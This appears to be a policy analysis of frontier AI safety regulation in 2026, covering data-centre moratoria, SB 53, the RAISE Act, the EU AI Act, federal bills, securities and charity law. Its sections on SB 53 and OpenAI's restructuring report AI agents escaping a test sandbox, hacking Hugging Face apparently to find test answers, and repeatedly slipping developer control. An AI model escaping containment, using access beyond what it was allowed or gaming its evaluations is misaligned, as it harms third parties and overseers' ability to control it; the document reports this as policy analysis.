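A rough calculation from these figures starts with Heatmap's $260 billion and needs a cost per gigawatt, which depends on whether developers include chips in their announced prices. Heatmap's data for 2025 show at least 4.7 GW of cancellations, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*, worth less than the $130 billion total for the third quarter of 2026. That suggests less than $28 billion per gigawatt, so the middle case below uses $25 billion. The shares of projects that companies would have built or moved are guesses.

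| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per GW | $50 billion | $25 billion | $15 billion |
| Cancelled capacity | 5.2 GW | 10.4 GW | 17.3 GW |
| Share that companies would really have built | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Share of this that moves elsewhere | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Net loss | 0.1 GW | 1.3 GW | 6.5 GW |
| Loss as a share of 18 GW | 0.7% | 7% | 36% |
| Delay in compute | 2 days | 20 days | 4 months |

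The last row uses the earlier formula for chip controls, ln k/ln g, with g = 4 and k = 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of compute lost. Threefold yearly gains from better algorithms would shorten the delay in capabilities to about 11 days in the middle case and a little over two months in the high case.

Even these delays are probably overestimates. The calculation assumes that the whole loss falls in a single year, but the cancelled projects would have opened over several. It also assumes that frontier AI developers lose as large a share as everyone else, though they can outbid most other customers for the remaining space. However, the count of cancellations omits projects that data-centre developers never proposed because they expected a refusal. The number of such projects may be growing, since Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) finds that local and state governments increasingly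 restrict data centres before anyone proposes one.

In Gan's model, a joint slowdown lowers the probability of catastrophe by one to two percentage points per month. At that rate, a 20-day delay would lower it by about one point, and a four-month delay by about four to eight. A shortage of data centres would probably achieve less, because it also leaves safety researchers short of compute and does not require companies to protect those researchers' share. It also slows only developers who rely on American sites. Losing 20 days would hardly affect a lead of about half a year over China, but losing four months would use up most of it.

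A national moratorium would have a much larger effect. If Congress stopped all construction and upgrades for a year and no capacity moved abroad, frontier developers would end the year with about a quarter of the compute they would otherwise have had. Algorithms would keep improving, so capabilities would fall about seven months behind. By Gan's figures, that could lower the probability of catastrophe by roughly 7 to 14 percentage points. Companies could recover some of the loss by diverting chips from customers to training, and an overhang could build up if chips kept improving during the moratorium.

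How the moratorium ended would matter as much as its length. A town's ban can expire without any change in how companies test their models. The Sanders bill would halt construction until federal officials had the power to approve AI products before release, which would give companies a strong reason to accept a law granting that power. But a Congress willing to pass such a law could do so without stopping construction first.

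## What have rules written for safety achieved?

Some governments have written rules specifically to prevent an AI catastrophe. Those in force mainly require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious accidents, which many of these companies previously did voluntarily. As far as the public record shows, none of these rules has stopped a frontier model or delayed its release.

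### Four rules

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first American state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, and most of its requirements apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

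SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only certain causes, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment noted at the time. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. She complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended version closely tracks California's law (Cooley, *New York's Frontier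 AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). New York's law is still stricter than California's because it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and lets the state's financial regulator write further rules. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law focused on transparency and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

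The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will, which can be long before release. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A code of practice explains how to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way.

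President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It required developers training the largest models to tell the federal government about the training, the security of the weights and safety test results. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Safety Institute, which the department set up in response to the order, still exists as CAISI, the body that tested DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3.

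| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act | 2023 US order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold (operations) | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | No incident duty |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $10,000 or a year in prison |
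| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Revoked |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe the EU $600 million in penalties, but could owe California at most $1 million for one violation.

### Who falls below the thresholds?

Training compute is easy to measure, but thresholds based on it increasingly miss capable models. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American ones. OpenAI is still a covered company if any of its other models passed 10^26, which is very likely. Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 with less than a tenth of the compute, falls below every general threshold in the table. The European Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but California has no similar power.

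The thresholds will increasingly miss smaller companies that reach the leading developers' abilities a year or two later, some of which publish their weights. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Leading developers will keep passing the threshold because they also use more compute each year. However, SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year, starting in 2027.

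### What companies were already doing

Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. A typical framework names dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes tests for them. It also lists the safeguards the company will put in place before it releases a model with those abilities. All of this came before SB 53 and before the EU's duties took effect, so the frameworks' existence is not evidence that the laws worked.

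The laws probably did make companies publish safety documentation more promptly. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its safety documentation, and xAI released Grok 4 about six weeks before publishing any. Both companies received some bad publicity but faced no other consequences. A large developer that did the same with a frontier model today would break California law, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* gives missing disclosures as one example of a potential violation. Companies have also begun sending California summaries about their internal models, though the public can't read them.

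SB 53 also made voluntary promises legally binding by requiring each company to follow its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this rule when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as highly capable at hacking, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model pursuing its own goals. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

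The dispute exposes a weakness in the approach. Each company writes the standard it has to meet, and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Legal liability gives companies a reason to promise less, but so does competition, and there isn't enough public evidence to separate their effects.

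Outside testing remains mostly voluntary in the United States. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. In the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed the danger that AI agents inside a company might act against its wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, though no law required them to. The EU's code calls for outside evaluation in most cases.

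Employees are another possible source of information, and SB 53 bans retaliation against some of those who report dangers. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on weaker general laws.

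### The attack that SB 53 did not cover

The law's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. KQED reports that the models had apparently reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

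SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. The law covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and other harm only if it is catastrophic. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. KQED takes this exemption to cover OpenAI's test, which is debatable because OpenAI was measuring hacking, not deception. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials also concluded that the attack fell below the reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, five days after Hugging Face had publicly reported a break-in.

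The EU's code seems to fit the attack better, since it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Such reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then used other powers to investigate OpenAI. His office served the company with a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). By then, 15 states had also demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026).

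Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint's first page cites California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, but not SB 53. SB 53 may still come into the case, because the unfair-practices law lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes. Bonta wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the practices he considers dangerous, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

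No court has ruled on these allegations. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation and handing over little beyond blog posts and redacted messages. But the complaint also disclosed that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Regulators learned this because they were investigating a possible breach of general laws that are much older than modern AI. The law California had passed to reveal such dangers had not required OpenAI to report the incident that started the investigation.

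### How reliable are the disclosures?

A company can publish a long, mostly candid report and still leave readers with the wrong impression on the most important point. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report ran to 186 pages. It disclosed that a gap in a filter meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was impressed that the company had revealed alarming facts it didn't have to disclose.

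If AI's help with research speeds up progress enough, the time available to notice and correct mistakes could shrink quickly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was more certain about the size of this speedup in its public report than in the private version. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In private, it gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

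METR, which had read the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The 1.5 percent difference from two is far too small to measure, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The distinction mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by then.

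On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers speed up. Publishing the evidence could intensify the race between developers, but officials could see it in confidence. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

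SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. "Not yet by a factor of 2" matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it would almost certainly be exempt. METR could correct the impression it gave only because Anthropic had shared the private report, and companies set the terms of such access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but didn't, and the reviewers say their conclusions didn't change. A less cooperative company could have refused them access, and the error would probably have stood.

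### The defence of visibility

It may be unfair to judge these laws by whether they have stopped a model, because most were not designed to. The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for SB 53. Because AI changes so fast, legislators who set detailed standards early may lock in bad ones, but if they wait for proof of danger, the harm may already have happened. So the law lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, requires them to publish the evidence, and gives the state some power to check it. Legislators can then use what they learn to write stricter rules. The idea comes from a group of experts that Newsom convened after an earlier veto, which published its findings in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

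A rule can also reduce catastrophic risk without delaying anything, as better safety research does in Gan's model. If published frameworks led companies to copy each other's best precautions, the benefit could be large even if no company cancelled a release.

But if the defence is right, SB 53 should produce useful evidence, and in its first year most of the important evidence came from elsewhere. Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the July attack voluntarily. The figure of more than 80 losses of control came from an investigation that relied on other laws, and METR learned about Anthropic's acceleration by invitation. Officials may have learned more from the confidential summaries, which outsiders can't judge. The state's first public digest of incident reports is not due until 2027 and will omit anything below the threshold.

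Officials also need the power to act on what they learn. SB 53 doesn't let California block a release or shut down a model. Federal officials used export controls when they wanted Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026, and Anthropic had earlier limited access to Mythos voluntarily. Each of these actions did more to restrict a particular model than all the safety statutes combined.

The defence is stronger as a claim about politics. New York and Illinois followed California, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation. It is also easier to strengthen an existing law than to pass a new one. A month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI itself asked California to expand SB 53's safeguards, according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026).

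### What SB 1047 would have done

California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $500 million of compute, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $50 million, which is 50 times the maximum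 under SB 53.

Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, quoted by KQED, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". This worry is reasonable, as Kimi K2.5 shows, but it is unlikely to have been his main reason, because the law he signed a year later uses the same compute threshold. Industry opposition and fear of driving companies away probably mattered more. Pho reports that eight of California's members of Congress had taken the unusual step of intervening against the state bill.

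SB 53 dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement (Silberman and Craig, 2025). Legislators then cut the bill further, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes those cuts to lobbying by the technology industry.

The vetoed bill might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Its ban on dangerous releases would not have applied, because OpenAI was testing its models internally. The safety plan and audits it required might have exposed the weak test environment, but auditors could easily have missed a software flaw that nobody knew about. The bill would probably have forced OpenAI to report the attack within 72 hours, since its definition of an incident included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. But an incident also had to raise the risk of mass harm, and lawyers could have argued over whether the attack did.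 Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told KQED that he still considers SB 53 strong, but Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original.

Newsom has since moved closer to Wiener's position. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans that revived parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), go beyond the bill he vetoed. The state would set minimum safety standards itself, and independent testers would check models during training as well as before release. Officials could cap the use of AI to design its own successors and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsom has already signed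 two preparatory laws, which set up a system of independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors. The rest of the plan needs legislation, and he leaves office in January 2027.

### The federal bills

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. The proposal with the longest record is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the proposal took only seven weeks to go from a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, to a bill with four more sponsors from both parties.

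In the draft, CAISI would license the auditors, and each violation could cost a company $1 million. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft also fixed the flaw that the Hugging Face attack exposed, since an event could count as a critical safety incident without causing harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But the draft left out deception by a model, which the state laws include. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

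*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Evaluators inside a company could have seen the escapes at OpenAI and the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

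Safety bills have tended to lose their strongest provisions as they come closer to passing. SB 1047 was followed by the weaker SB 53, and New York's proposed ban on dangerous releases became a requirement to publish plans. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, which would restrict developers most, is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

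## Does the motive behind a rule change what the rule does?

A rule's motive shapes what its drafters write and how officials use any discretion the rule gives them. Once the text is precise and courts enforce it, the motive makes little further difference. Securities law and charity law were not written to address AI, yet they have produced disclosures and commitments from AI companies that the safety laws did not.

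### Two views

One view is that a rule's effect depends only on its text and enforcement. If officials keep a chip out of a Chinese data centre, nobody can train a model on it there, whether the officials were worried about missiles or human extinction. The other view is that motive determines whom a rule covers, what triggers it, how officials enforce it and when they trade it away.

The first view is right about a rule if someone who already knew the rule's full text and enforcement record would not change their forecast of its effects after learning the motive. It is nearly right about the GDPR. European judges interpret a law in light of its aims, but those aims are written into the law, and what legislators privately wanted hardly matters. Motive matters a great deal for the letter that shut down Fable 5. Export law barely specifies when officials may send such a letter, so anyone trying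 to predict the next one has to guess what the officials want.

### Four ways motive can matter

A rule aimed at a rival doesn't restrict developers at home. The November 2026 rule on remote access limits how many chips a Chinese company can rent without a licence, but an American company can rent 100,000 without one. This makes sense for a government worried about losing a race, but the companies most likely to lose control of a frontier model are American. Anyone can see this gap in the text, as a defender of the first view could point out, but the motive explains why nobody is trying to close it. The four chip bills pending in November all concern foreign buyers, foreign data centres or foreign factories.

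A rule aimed at one danger tends not to cover others. The executive order of June 2026 selects models for review by their hacking ability, so a model that could help design a pathogen would escape review if it were poor at hacking. However, rules motivated by safety can have the same weakness. SB 53, for example, did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

Companies can also comply with a safety law without fulfilling the motive behind it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new framework to satisfy SB 53 and the EU's code. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, compared it with the company's older voluntary framework. The older framework provides for stopping development when a model reaches critical capabilities and applies to models used inside the company. The new one drops the commitment to stop and mostly covers models released outside the company. SB 53's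 penalties apply to the new, weaker framework. This supports the first view, since OpenAI responded to the law's text rather than its sponsors' hopes.

Officials can use a discretionary power to bargain or to punish. The executive order never defines the "trusted partners" who can get new models early, and Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that arrangements like this let the White House reward allies and punish enemies. One law firm has already advised companies that want to be trusted partners to approach agencies early. In Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026), the industry complains that companies have to deal with personalities and politics as much as with policy. Officials can also undercut their own programmes. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that withdrawing Anthropic's models from all foreign users had made the administration's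 plan to promote AI exports irrelevant. This discretion matters for catastrophic risk because a company can spend its effort on staying in favour instead of on safeguards.

Finally, a rule may last only as long as its original reason. The US government has twice relaxed its limits on chip sales to China in return for a share of the revenue, and better relations between the two countries could end the remaining limits without making AI any safer. But a safety motive doesn't protect a rule much either. President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety lasted just under 15 months, while the GDPR has applied since 2018. A rule's legal form seems to predict its survival better than its motive does, because a president can revoke an order alone, while repealing a statute takes a legislative majority. Motive matters mainly because it determines who will defend the rule. Privacy groups are fighting to keep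 the GDPR strict, and they would do so even if AI companies were perfectly safe.

### When courts look behind the stated reason

American courts mostly take the first view. Outside areas such as racial and religious discrimination, judges rarely strike down a statute because legislators had a bad motive. Agencies face more scrutiny because federal law requires them to explain their decisions, and courts sometimes don't believe the explanation.

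The leading case is *Department of Commerce v. New York*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2019. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had added a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. But the evidence showed that his own department "went to great lengths to elicit the request", according to the opinion, which Steptoe quotes.

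The Court held that the Constitution and the Census Act allowed the question, but it sent the decision back to the department by five votes to four because the evidence did not match Ross's explanation, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York*. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, says the explanation was reasonable in itself but failed because Ross had contrived it. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions", the Sun Journal reported.

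Few challengers will be able to meet this standard. Roberts distinguished the census case from the typical one, in which an agency has both stated and unstated reasons. A court will not reject a genuine reason just because officials also had an unstated one. Challengers usually can't look beyond the records the agency hands over unless they first make a strong showing of bad faith. Ballotpedia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* traces this exception to a 1971 case about a highway through a park in Memphis, and notes that the dissenters in 2019 feared a wave of challenges based purely on pretext. Even when a challenger wins, the court only sends the decision back, and the agency can try again with an honest reason, though Ross's department ran out of time before the census forms had to be printed.

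So an agency that restricts chips for security reasons while also hoping for an advantage in trade talks faces little legal risk. The risk is even lower for export controls, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from this kind of review. A company that thinks officials are using export controls to punish it has to show that they exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

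The same doctrine limits anyone who wants to reduce catastrophic risk while giving a different reason. Suppose a federal agency delayed data centres because its head feared human extinction, but gave water use as the only reason. If internal emails revealed this, a court could throw out the decision, even if the concern about water was reasonable.

### Securities law and Anthropic's threshold

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement describing its business and its risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement contains an important falsehood or is misleading because it leaves something out. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Congress passed the act to protect investors after the 1929 crash.

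Anthropic filed its first version on 26 October 2026 and amended it twice in the next 15 days. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the three versions' statements on AI speeding up the company's own research. In October, Anthropic said it had not designated any current model as exceeding its threshold, and warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that it had already noticed one late, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold.

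The threshold requires more than a doubling in the pace of progress. Automated research, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic's policy counts the threshold as met if the company observes the doubling or expects it. This is sensible, because by the time a faster trend shows up in test scores, the research behind those scores is already finished.

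Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the filing probably made the news public sooner. That may be all it did, since Anthropic had promised the day before to publish more on acceleration soon, and METR had just published its own assessment.

The potential liability gives a company good reason to be careful. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a sale of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $61 billion at the midpoint. Damages under the act cannot exceed the offering price, so buyers could recover at most about $61 billion if the filing misled them and the shares became worthless. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk is $1 million per violation.

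But the act exists to protect investors, which limits what everyone else can learn from it. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also had METR redact evidence that included forecasts for future models. And an investor may see faster research as good news. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the first filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over improving AI. He thinks the company plays down the danger to sound like a normal business. However, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

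Securities law also does not require Anthropic to do anything about the threshold except describe it accurately. The company's safety policy does include plans for this stage, such as recording critical development work and using AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by employees and AI systems. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

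### Charity law and OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which gives two state attorneys general a power over it that they don't have over Google or Meta. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, because its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone.

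OpenAI's first plan for restructuring would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes how attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California pressed the company to change the plan. Under the final plan, the nonprofit controls a new for-profit company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which took effect that October, contains Bonta's conditions. Delaware's conditions are similar.

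| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests | The memorandum doesn't define "safety and security issues" |
| The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security | A separate contract sets out this right, and the public hasn't seen it |
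| The committee can require precautions, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | The committee may do this but never has to |
| The committee's chair, and within a year one more director, must sit only on the nonprofit's board | The other directors can sit on both boards |
| The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them | This lasts only while the nonprofit keeps a special class of shares, which it may give up |
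| OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission | The memorandum gives the state no explicit veto |
| The company must report publicly each year on progress towards its mission | The report need not cover any particular safety topic |

The first condition is unusually strict because it bars OpenAI's directors from weighing shareholders' financial interests at all when they decide a safety question. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and according to its filing, it must balance that purpose against its shareholders' financial interests.

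Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had also caused delays. Not For Private Gain reports this testimony but notes that outsiders don't know when or why the delays happened. Even so, no safety statute has been shown to cause as many formal delays. The committee already had this authority in September 2024, before the restructuring, so the attorneys general preserved it rather than created it. They deserve more credit for preserving the nonprofit's control of the company, which OpenAI had planned to end.

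The Hugging Face attack was a much harder test for the committee. In late June 2026 OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's hacking evaluations, but said there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. The committee has authority over the development of models as well as their release, so it could in principle have intervened, but nobody has said publicly whether it knew. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company.

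OpenAI has met at least one condition since then. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026 as its second independent director. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics, notes that nine of the 11 directors still sit on both boards. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's 2025 tax filing also dropped all references to safety from its description of the mission. This shouldn't change the directors' duties, because the memorandum relies on the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, but it suggests that OpenAI has little enthusiasm for those duties.

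The memorandum sets no fines, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. Delaware served OpenAI with a subpoena after the attack, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). The California Department of Justice's November lawsuit names both the nonprofit and the company, but Bonta brought it under general business and nuisance law.

The memorandum also reflects Bonta's other aims. Its first condition keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California, and the company must give 21 days' notice before moving them out of the state, the same notice it must give before changing its mission. The attorney general could bargain for jobs as well as safety. This method works only on a company that started as a charity.

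### Two safety institutes with new names

In 2025 the British and American governments each changed the stated purpose of an AI safety body, which comes close to a test of whether motive matters.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute added a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the interior ministry. Its work on catastrophic risk continued much as before. It kept testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, and in July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended.

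The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said the renamed body would support American innovation. He also told it to evaluate AI from rival countries and guard against burdensome foreign rules. CAISI kept its voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but its publications changed. In late 2024, the old institute and its British counterpart published pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. CAISI's most prominent reports since then cover Chinese models. The first, on DeepSeek, measured how easily attackers could hijack the models and how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives.

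The new motive seems to have affected which models the institute tested and which results it published more than the testing itself, since a hacking test works the same way whatever its purpose. As a result, the US government has published more about models that trail the frontier than about the leading ones. The renaming may not be the cause, because the institute also lost its first director that year and had to follow a new president's priorities. The new name may have helped the institute survive President Trump's repeal of the order behind it.

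### The Montreal Protocol

The best historical case for the first view is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals. These chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. CFCs also trap thousands of times more heat per tonne than carbon dioxide, so the treaty slowed global warming, although that was not its purpose.

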